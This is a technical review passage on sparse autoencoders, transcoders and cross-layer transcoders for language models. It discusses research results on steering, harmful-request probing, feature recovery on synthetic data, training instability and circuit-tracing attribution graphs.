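The selected latents scored about three times as high as the SAEs in AxBench, but selection explains only part of the increase. In Arad and colleagues' rerun without selection, the score was already about 50% higher than in AxBench at layer 20 and almost three times as high at layer 31. They suggest that this difference may have come from sampling different instructions or from unstable ratings by the language model judge. Compared with the rerun, selection improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

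The comparison with other methods also somewhat favors SAEs. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so dropping a latent appears to drop its concept too, while the baselines' averages cover all the concepts. The selected latents don't help someone who needs to steer towards a dropped concept. Prompting also remained about twice as effective, but the result weakens the claim that SAE directions are inherently bad for steering, and it required no change to the Gemma Scope SAEs.

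Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested the same idea across designs. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six values of L0, and scored each SAE on automated interpretability and on steering. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked oppositely) / all pairs

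A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. Here τ was 0.298, so in about 65% of pairs the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering. The relation was clearest in the sparsest SAEs, where τ was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. There was no clear relation at an L0 of 160 or more.

They then selected latents in a new way. For each latent, they measured how far amplifying it changed the probability of the model's most likely next token, and they favoured latents with the largest changes in either direction. With these latents, τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Averaged over the three models, the steering scores were:

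| Design | No selection | Selected by output score | Selected by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.155 | 0.233 | 0.346 |
| Gated | 0.124 | 0.278 | 0.280 |
| TopK | 0.169 | 0.256 | 0.309 |
| JumpReLU | 0.133 | 0.244 | 0.315 |
| BatchTopK | 0.163 | 0.289 | 0.444 |

Without selection, the best and worst designs were only 0.045 apart, while selecting latents by the change in confidence added at least 0.14 for every design. The ranking of designs also depended on the selection method. ReLU SAEs came last with the output score and second with the change in confidence. Someone who tested only one selection method could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the newer designs were better.

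The scores in the last column are probably a little too high, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. Each SAE's concepts also came from its own latents, so the SAEs were not all used to steer towards the same concepts.

Both selection methods still look for one good latent at a time, although feature splitting can spread a concept over several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe for the concept steer about equally well. It suggests adding these split latents to the ones with the highest statistical scores.

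### What a better SAE could have fixed

After their own experiments, Smith and colleagues listed four possible reasons why sparse probes did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar harmful requests:

| Possible reason | Would a better SAE help? |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, is not a simple combination of a few concepts | No |
| It is such a combination, but the SAE did not learn those concepts cleanly | Yes |
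| The dictionary lacks some of the directions that the task needs | Yes |
| The dictionary represents accidental patterns in the training data just as well as the relevant concepts | No, but removing the misleading latents might |

They guessed that several of these contributed. The loss in the reconstruction is consistent with a dictionary that is missing some directions, because some of the information never reached x̂. But the probe on the full reconstruction still scored 0.951, so x̂ kept most of the information.

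If harmful intent is a mixture of very many concepts, a linear probe can still detect it by adding up small contributions from every entry of the activation vector, but a short list of latents cannot, even if each latent matches a feature perfectly. Smith and colleagues suggested that this could be a fundamental problem with SAEs, since people want to isolate exactly this kind of concept. Alternatively, they suggested that the concept may be vague and depend on the values of whoever labelled the data, although it would then be surprising that the linear probe transferred so well to other datasets.

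Accidental patterns probably mattered less in this experiment, because the team had already removed those it found from the data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on three datasets with shifted test data. For each, they took the eight latents that best separated the classes and had a language model rank them by relevance to the task. Dropping the less relevant latents raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for one dataset and 0.052 for another. For the third, all eight seemed necessary. The gains were small compared with the losses the shift had caused.

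Another failure appeared in a dataset where the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. The SAE had a latent described as "mentions of living rooms", which alone reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English test data. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. When they translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

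This latent was relevant to the task and almost perfect on familiar data, but its description was too broad because it left out the restriction to English. In terms of DeepMind's list, the SAE had not learned the concept cleanly, so a better SAE could in principle have helped. More French training text might have produced a latent that covers both languages. So might a Matryoshka SAE, if the loss on a small prefix favoured one general latent over separate ones for each language. Kantamneni and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs in a side comparison of eight designs, but they report average scores over many datasets, which don't show whether any latent covered both languages. It therefore remains unclear whether the training data or the design caused the failure.

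No change to the SAE could have beaten the linear probe by a meaningful margin on DeepMind's task, because the probe already scored 0.999 on the OOD data, about 0.001 below the maximum. The test could still show that one SAE was better than another. For example, finetuning raised the score of the probe on the reconstruction from 0.951 to 0.960, still well below the maximum.

Because of this ceiling, the experiment could not have shown the advantage on unfamiliar data that Smith and colleagues had hoped for. The result still counts against the SAEs, because the team would also have counted it in their favour if they had come close to the baseline in a genuinely different way. In hindsight, the team was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should do better on unfamiliar data. An ideal dictionary would contain latents for misleading patterns as well as for danger and violence, and a sparse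 probe fitted only to the training data would not obviously select the right ones.

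## Which failures recur across variants?

Several failures have recurred across SAE designs. SAEs can miss most of the true features in artificial data, partly random dictionaries score about as well as fully trained ones, latents change between training runs, and even very large dictionaries leave part of the activation vector unexplained. Shared assumptions about how models represent information probably explain some of these failures, but they can't explain the ones on artificial data that satisfies those assumptions exactly. Design changes have helped with other failures. Dropping the L1 penalty removed shrinkage, and Matryoshka training greatly reduced absorption.

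### Missing known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them, with strengths around 1. They then trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the sparsity of the data. They counted a feature as recovered if the cosine between its direction and some decoder column was above 0.8 (an angle of less than about 37 degrees).

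In one version of the data, all features were equally frequent. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 6% of samples down to three in a million, which is closer to what researchers see in real models.

| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
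| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

The three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance with equal frequencies, and all four explained about 71% with realistic ones. Part of the reason is that the most frequent 8% of features in the realistic version account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance by learning those and approximating the rest. The recovered features were almost all frequent. Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent.

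Absorption cannot be the cause, because it requires one feature to imply another and these features occurred independently. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because keeping exactly 20 latents on every sample limits the alternative solutions that training can find.

The test is demanding, however. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so 20 active features produce interference of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 along an inactive feature's direction. With 3,180 inactive features, about 40 will by chance score higher than a typical active one, even if the encoder uses the true directions. If Gemma 2 2B had 160 active features with random directions in its 2,304 dimensions, the interference would be only about 0.26, though real features may overlap more than random directions do.

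TopK also came first when Korznikov and colleagues used a public generator with correlated and hierarchical features. The average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK, depending on k, and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other three designs.

But Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found conditions in which TopK fails too. They used 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per sample, and they increased the number of features in steps. They paired each true feature with one latent and averaged the cosines. With equally frequent features, the results were:

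| True features | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 |

With 12,288 features, random directions would score roughly 0.14, so the TopK SAE had learned almost nothing about the true directions. The older ReLU design did better. Which design succeeds therefore depends on the data, and nobody knows which artificial data best resemble a real model.

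### A fault in the encoder

Choi and colleagues also showed that a sparse dictionary can succeed where these SAEs fail. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation vector x, an optimisation procedure searches for the non-negative activations a that minimise

½‖x − W_D a − b_D‖² + λ‖a‖₁

ConSDL's first step brings back the L1 penalty and its shrinkage, so a second step recalculates the chosen latents' activations without the penalty. The method then updates the dictionary, with an extra penalty on latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction. ConSDL recovered the true directions and activations almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, which paired each of four feature counts with each of four degrees of imbalance in feature frequency.

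A further experiment shows why the encoder matters during training. The researchers kept the dictionaries of trained TopK SAEs fixed and used optimisation to find better activations. With 3,072 features, the correlation between the true and estimated activations rose from 0.862 to 0.947. With 12,288 features it stayed at 0.023, because poor activations during training had already produced a wrong dictionary. Finding better activations after training does little to help in that case.

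BeFOND (Vafaii and colleagues), which like ConSDL has no encoder, improved results on a real model. The results of the two methods suggest that some of the recurring failures come from the quick, one-pass encoder rather than from sparse dictionaries themselves. However, ConSDL's near-perfect results were on data that really are sparse sums of fixed directions.

### Partly random dictionaries

To see whether the usual scores depend on learning features, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while restricting what they could learn. They used three controls:

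- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder columns keep their random starting directions. The encoder still trains.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder columns can move, but the cosine with their starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights keep their random values, so training can adjust only each latent's threshold and the decoder.

They summarised the results as 0.87 for the controls against 0.90 for trained SAEs on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on single-latent probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on the fact-swapping test RAVEL. These figures look like near-equality, but they come from different controls. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

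| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No control matched the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder kept about 87% of the trained SAE's lead over chance on single-latent probing. On RAVEL, where leaving the model unchanged would score about 0.5, it kept only about a quarter of the trained SAE's lead over that baseline. Probing is easier to pass by luck, since some of the 73,728 latents are bound to correlate with any given concept.

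The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because its latents can easily align in part with real features. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that these latents could hardly align with real features, since they calculated that the chance of any starting direction lying within the permitted distance of a given feature is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. But partial alignment doesn't require starting that close. If r is a latent's starting direction and f is a feature direction at right angles to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong alignment.

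Tightening the constraint supports this reading. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the alignment to about 0.31, lowered the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681. Freezing the decoder completely, with the same kind of random start, lowered it to 0.562. Some learning of directions therefore seems to matter for RAVEL, although surprisingly little is enough.

Across several layers, models and designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, a trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 on single-latent probing, and the best control scored 0.758. The RAVEL scores on that layer were all close to 0.5, so they provide little evidence about any version.

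The gaps are still small for ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on scores that researchers have used as evidence of real features. TopK succeeded on artificial data but had no special advantage here.

Interpretability scores are especially easy to misread. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88, and even with a frozen encoder about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. People make the same mistake. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single entries of a language model's activation vector. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 82% for random directions and only 14% for random sets of sentences. Sentences that lie far along the same direction tend to resemble each other, whether or not the model uses that direction.

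None of this proves that the trained SAEs found no features. A test on which random and trained dictionaries score the same cannot show which of them contains features, but another test might. For example, Shi and colleagues report that a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs when researchers edited a few latents to change which of two people GPT-2 small named at the end of a sentence. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs.

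The controls mainly weaken the favourable evidence for newer designs, since much of that evidence comes from interpretability, probing and RAVEL scores. They weaken the negative results much less, because a comparison with a linear probe doesn't depend on any latent matching a feature.

### Models with random weights

Another control is to train an SAE as usual, but on a language model that has not been trained. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that SAEs find apparent features even in such a model. One likely reason is that random weights still turn different tokens into different activation vectors, so a latent can respond to a particular word even though the model has learned nothing about it.

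In chess models, however, this control separates learned structure from structure in the input. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs trained on a random transformer of the same architecture scored only 0.11 at identifying board properties and 0.01 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.48 and 0.85 for the best SAEs on the trained model. The SAEs on the trained model must have found something the model had learned.

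Scores can be misleading even in chess. At an early layer, where probes found little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52 on reconstructing the board. Excluding pieces on their starting squares, which anyone could guess without following the game, reduced the score to 0.01. Most tests on language models have no equivalent way to remove the easy cases.

### Different latents from different runs

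If latents corresponded to a model's own features, two SAEs trained on that model with different random starting values should learn roughly the same latents. To test this, Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs, including ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, on two vision models and two small language models. They trained every configuration three times. For each pair of runs, they matched the latents one to one and measured the average cosine between decoder columns and the average correlation between activations.

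ConSDL scored 0.84 on directions and 0.78 on activations. The six SAE designs averaged about 0.71 and 0.57, inferred from ConSDL's reported gains over them. The best SAE design on directions came within 2% of ConSDL, but no SAE design did well on both measures.

In the artificial data, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true features, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. This makes agreement a useful indirect measure when the true features are unknown, but the same mistake can recur in every run. For example, absorption lowers the training loss, so two SAEs could agree well because both had absorbed the same feature.

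Duplicate latents can also inflate measured agreement between runs. On the language model Pythia-160M, ConSDL without its penalty on similar latents had slightly higher agreement between runs (a cosine of 0.84) than the full method (0.81). But 3,191 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates, while the full method had none.

Other studies disagree about how unstable SAEs are. Shi and colleagues report one comparison of two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, in which 94% of the first SAE's latents had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also describe a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents responded mainly to rare surface patterns in the text. Individually they differed between runs, but together they covered much the same subspaces,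 just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. An SAE may therefore find the same information in every run but divide it differently among its latents.

The amount of training data also affects which latents appear. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. A latent counted as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine above 0.7 with those of the same reference latent. The shares were:

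| Model | ReLU, 5 million tokens | ReLU, 50 million tokens | BatchTopK, 5 million tokens | BatchTopK, 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.4% | 47.3% | 2.2% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6% | 29.5% | 1.1% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 23.5% | 32.2% | 1.7% | 14.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens also did about as well at single-latent probing as those trained on 500 million. Despite these similar scores, the SAEs had almost entirely different latents by a strict matching standard. Under a looser test, which required only that a latent's encoder and decoder both point to the same counterpart, 67% of the BatchTopK latents matched.

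These figures may even overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, such matches would be very unlikely by chance, so the two SAEs probably started from the same random initial values.

Ghosh and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs shared more latents with their reference than BatchTopK SAEs did in all three models. Delisle and Tan had also linked the L1 penalty to more stable latents. However, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared had different L0 values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

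### Different latents at different sizes

Even if every run found the same features, that would not show how finely to divide them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) defined canonical units as unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). Shi and colleagues summarise two of the paper's tests.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding latents unlike any in the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by about 10%, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

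"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and explained about 55% of the variation among the columns, using about four latents per column. Many of the first SAE's latents therefore look like combinations of simpler parts, as in feature composition.

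The meta-SAE was itself an SAE, so the parts it found may not be the model's own units either. It used only the decoder columns, so its success does not show that the language model uses those parts separately. Still, the tests make it hard to treat any one dictionary as the definitive list of the model's units.

ConSDL made runs agree more but did not remove this dependence on dictionary size. On one vision model, Choi and colleagues found a single latent for golden retrievers in a small ConSDL dictionary. In a dictionary four times as large, six latents covered details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. In contrast, the ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever latent at both sizes. Both levels of detail may be useful, and neither is obviously correct.

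### Error that larger dictionaries do not remove

If an SAE's errors came only from missing features, a large enough dictionary should make them disappear. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how the unexplained share of the variance falls as dictionaries grow. Shi and colleagues give their fit for public SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where N is the number of latents:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317)

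The formula gives about 31% with 16,384 latents and about 22% with roughly a million. More latents would lower the percentage further, but never below 18.6%. That limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone has tested, so it may not be real.

SAE reconstruction error is partly predictable. A linear regression on the original activation vector predicted the entries of the error vector with an average R² of 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the SAE. It predicted the squared size of the error better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same passages as smaller ones. Random noise would not show these patterns, so SAEs must leave out something systematic.

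Engels and colleagues suggest that the error combines features the SAE has not learned, a dense component present on most tokens, and distortions the SAE itself introduces. A bigger dictionary should help with the unlearned features but would do little for the dense component, because representing it would require features that are active on almost every token, which sparse training discourages. Their estimates of each part are uncertain because they rely on assumptions about which errors a linear regression can predict.

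Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to describe the error of their TopK SAEs, so the pattern is not confined to one collection. They suspected that activations contain some unstructured material that no dictionary handles well. Doubling the number of latents reduced the part of the error that depends on size by about 16% on GPT-2 small, but by only about 3% on purely random data.

This leftover error may help explain why DeepMind's linear probe did worse on SAE reconstructions, but nobody has shown that the lost information lay in a dense component.

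### Assumptions that all the designs share

All these SAEs share three assumptions: features are directions, only a few are present at once, and one dictionary suits every input. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data that satisfied all three, so the failures on that data must come from the encoder, the training objective or the optimisation. The assumptions may also be wrong for real activations. Choi and colleagues give this as a possible reason why ConSDL was less consistent on real models than on artificial data.

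Days of the week illustrate the problem with directions. Researchers found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the seven days roughly on a circle. A circle needs only two dimensions, but an SAE can represent the days more sparsely with seven latents, one for each day. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so a latent pointing at Wednesday has a value of 1 on Wednesday and about 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday. With a threshold of 0.7, it is active only on Wednesday. Seven such latents reconstruct every day perfectly with an L0 of 1, whereas latents along the two axes would often need an L0 of 2.

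The seven latents, one for each day, are easy to read and would make good detectors. But they do not show that the days form a circle, which may matter if the model uses that circle to work out which day comes three days after Friday. The incentive to learn separate latents is the same with an L1 penalty, an L0 penalty or a fixed number of active latents, so switching between them would not remove it.

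Shi and colleagues describe evidence that this happens in practice. A 2026 study by Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. They counted how many latents it took to capture the curved shape representing each concept. Explained variance kept rising with more latents and levelled off only well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied. Individual latents covered local regions of the shape. For years, most SAEs had some latents for decades and others for the last digit.

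How much this counts against SAEs is disputed. Shi and colleagues note that twelve one-dimensional features, correlated in the right way, can also produce a circle when a network compresses them. A circular pattern therefore does not prove that the model has a two-dimensional feature. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, however, replacing only the circle's part of a layer's activation had most of the effect of replacing the whole activation, so the circle does carry the relevant information there.

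Sparsity can also be a poor guide when the data has very little structure. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues (2025) considered data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Two latents, one for each cluster, would describe what generated the data, but a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty over a wide range of penalty strengths. The extra latents captured accidental variation within the clusters. More training data would not have helped, because the comparison already assumed an unlimited amount.

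### Does a useful tool need a true dictionary?

Someone who wants to use an SAE as a tool may not care whether its latents are the model's real units. Smith and colleagues took much the same view. Two SAEs could divide up the same information differently and both detect harmful requests well.

In recent experiments, making latents more reproducible did not by itself make them better detectors. On Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues found no loss of probing accuracy in BatchTopK SAEs that shared only about 2% of their latents with the reference. ConSDL's latents were more consistent, but it did no better than ordinary SAEs on the 113 classification tasks assembled by Kantamneni and colleagues. On Pythia-160M, ConSDL and BatchTopK both scored 0.73 with one latent, and with five, ConSDL scored 0.78 and BatchTopK 0.80.

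Some uses of SAEs require more than a good score. If a researcher concludes that a model has no representation of deception because no latent corresponds to it, they are assuming that the dictionary is nearly complete. If a company uses a labeled latent to monitor a model, the SAE may have no equivalent latent after retraining. Claims about how a model reaches an answer are also weaker if another SAE that does equally well on every available measure would divide the computation differently.

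The reply makes the choice of baseline more important for detection and steering. A linear probe doesn't require a true dictionary either, so an SAE that offers just one of many possible ways to divide up the activations is worth using for these tasks only if it gets results that simpler methods cannot match.

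## Do the results apply to transcoders and cross-layer transcoders?

Besides detection and steering, researchers want to use sparse dictionaries to trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. A linear probe can't do this, because it shows that information is present but not how the model computed it or whether the model used it. Transcoders, sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input, suit this purpose better than SAEs. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) extend the idea to all layers at once.

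Smith and colleagues extended their pessimism about SAEs to transcoders without testing any transcoders. Transcoders do share several causes of SAE failures, including the pressure towards sparsity. In direct comparisons, transcoders have mostly had more interpretable latents than SAEs, but their advantage on other measures has been less consistent. Cross-layer transcoders add another problem, since they can describe a shorter computation than the one the model performs.

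### A layer's computation as the target

TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all receive an activation vector and try to return the same vector. A transcoder receives x, the input to an MLP block, and tries to produce y, the block's output:

h = σ(W_in x + b_in)

ŷ = W_out h + b_out

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + sparsity penalty

σ can be ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK, and TopK makes the penalty unnecessary. The formulas are almost the same as those of an SAE, but the task is different. Suppose a layer computes absolute values, so that −3 and 3 both become 3. An SAE trained on the output receives 3 in both cases and can reconstruct it with one latent. A transcoder receives −3 or 3 and needs one latent for negative inputs and another for positive ones, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its two latents correspond to the two branches of the computation, which can't be distinguished from the output alone.

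This difference matters for tracing circuits, the chains of features through which a model produces an answer. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that an SAE latent before an MLP may affect a later latent through very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder replaces those neurons with a few active latents. Its weights also connect latents in the same way on every input, so researchers can study a connection without choosing a prompt.

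Sparse latents are not well suited to every part of an MLP's computation. With 32 active latents, a transcoder can only apply a linear map of rank 32 or less, meaning that its output varies in at most 32 directions until the set of active latents changes. An MLP can apply a map of much higher rank. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a direct linear path from input to output, which makes a skip transcoder:

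ŷ = W_out TopK(W_in x + b_in) + W_skip x + b_out

The linear path computes whatever a single matrix can predict, and the latents account for the rest. This improves reconstruction, but part of the layer's computation passes through a large matrix that has no latents to inspect. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting that matrix to later work.

A CLT changes more than the target of a single layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs at Anthropic in which each latent reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xʲ is the residual stream at layer j, the latents there have activations

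aʲ = JumpReLU(W_encʲ xʲ)

and the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷˡ = Σⱼ W_decʲ→ˡ aʲ, summed over layers j = 1 to ℓ

The third layer's output, for example, is the sum of contributions from latents at layers 1, 2 and 3. All layers train together on the loss

Σ ‖yˡ − ŷˡ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all latents. The vector dᵢ is all of latent i's decoder columns joined end to end, and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active latent adds about λ to the penalty however active it is, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active latents.

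Sharing latents across layers is meant to prevent the dictionary from learning the same feature at each layer. It also means that CLTs take a lot of compute and memory to train. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one on the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents per layer, in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. These layers form 136 pairs of reading and writing layers, so a full set of decoders has about 18 billion parameters, while the language model itself has about 1 billion.

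### Which SAE faults carry over?

Changing the training target does not address faults that come from sparsity, the encoder or how people use latents. It might help with latents that fit an activation vector well but do not match the steps that produced it.

| Fault in SAEs | Does the cause remain in transcoders? |
|---|---|
| Absorption | Yes, because one merged latent still costs less than two |
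| Information lost in reconstruction | Yes, though a linear path can reduce the loss |
| Poor choice of latents for a task | Yes, because someone still has to choose them |
| Errors from a quick, one-pass encoder | Yes, because transcoders use the same kind of encoder |
| Latents that do not match the model's computation | Perhaps less, because the latents must predict the output from the input |
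| Repeated latents for one feature in several layers | Less in CLTs, which can share a latent across layers |

The new target could even be a disadvantage for detection. Suppose the residual stream carries information about harmful intent that a particular MLP does not use. An SAE trained on the residual stream is under some pressure to represent that information, because it has to reconstruct the whole vector. A transcoder for that MLP is under no such pressure, because the information does not affect the output it has to predict. A linear probe on the residual stream could still find the information.

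### Direct comparisons with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders were at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, interpretability and how well they preserved the model's predictions. But DeepMind's first Gemma Scope paper, also from 2024, reportedly found that transcoders did worse than SAEs on Gemma 2.

The comparison by Paulo and colleagues may help reconcile these results. They trained TopK SAEs and transcoders on the same MLP layers and the same 8 billion tokens of text. They then measured how well another language model could use a latent's description to judge whether the latent was active in a passage, which is called the detection score. They also measured how much the original model's loss rose when they replaced the MLP output with the SAE's or transcoder's reconstruction.

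| Model | Detection: SAE | Detection: transcoder | Detection: skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: transcoder | Loss increase: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, k = 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, k = 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M, k = 32 | 72.7% | not reported | 83.8% | 0.49% | not reported | 0.43% |
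| Llama 3.2 1B, k = 32 | 71.7% | not reported | 79.4% | 1.50% | not reported | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B, k = 32 | 75.8% | not reported | 79.6% | 1.60% | not reported | 0.53% |

Both plain transcoders and skip transcoders, which add a linear path, had clearly more interpretable latents than the SAEs. But on Pythia-160M, only the skip transcoders preserved the model's predictions better than the SAEs did; the plain ones did worse. The transcoders in the first Gemma Scope paper predate the linear path, so their poor result does not necessarily conflict with the good results for skip transcoders.

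The Gemma comparison in the table is less convincing than it looks, because the SAEs may have trained badly. In the four Gemma layers that Paulo and colleagues examined further, the SAEs explained only 17% to 22% of the variance, much less than SAEs usually do, while the skip transcoders explained 67% to 82%. Paulo and colleagues also left out the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues had used to reduce the number of dead latents in TopK SAEs. The gap was smaller on Llama, where the SAEs explained 58% to 93% of the variance.

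The transcoders' advantage mostly disappears on sparse probing, which is closer to the task that SAEs had failed. Across the three models with probing results, skip transcoders beat SAEs in 9 of the 16 layers where Paulo and colleagues report both scores. On Gemma, the SAEs won all three comparisons, by 0.9 to 4.0 percentage points, even though they explained so little of the variance. Absorption scores were very noisy, and the better method varied by layer. Paulo and colleagues had not expected transcoders to reduce absorption and suggested combining them with methods such as Matryoshka training.

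A test on a language model with known components gives better evidence that the new target can help. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active on any token. Every MLP output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, one for each active neuron. Most of these neurons are also easy to describe. The paper then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and k = 8, and matched each neuron to the latent with the most similar output direction.

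The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random directions would score roughly 0.24, so the transcoder beat chance by about twice as much as the SAE did. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also lower, at 0.010 against 0.038. This is surprising, because the SAE's input is the vector it has to reconstruct, and a dictionary of the true directions would have been ideal for it. The transcoder still did better with k = 4 or 16, and with BatchTopK or Matryoshka versions of both methods.

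The result suggests that some SAE faults come from reconstructing activations instead of predicting a computation's output. But 0.709 is well short of full recovery, even though the conditions suit transcoders unusually well. An ordinary model's MLP is not limited to eight active neurons, so it may have no short list of true directions to find.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

To trace a circuit, Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model by replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's reconstructions. Attention, which moves information between tokens, works as before. Each reconstruction is slightly wrong, and the errors can grow as later layers process them.

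For a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model that corrects every error. If an MLP's output along some direction is 10 and the CLT gives 7, an error term adds the missing 3. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values on that prompt. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original, and the latents affect one another linearly, apart from their activation thresholds. The error terms guarantee this exact match, so it is not evidence that the latents are right.

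An attribution graph displays this computation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible output tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t has the value

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the total weight of all the direct paths from s to t. The edges into a latent add up to its pre-activation.

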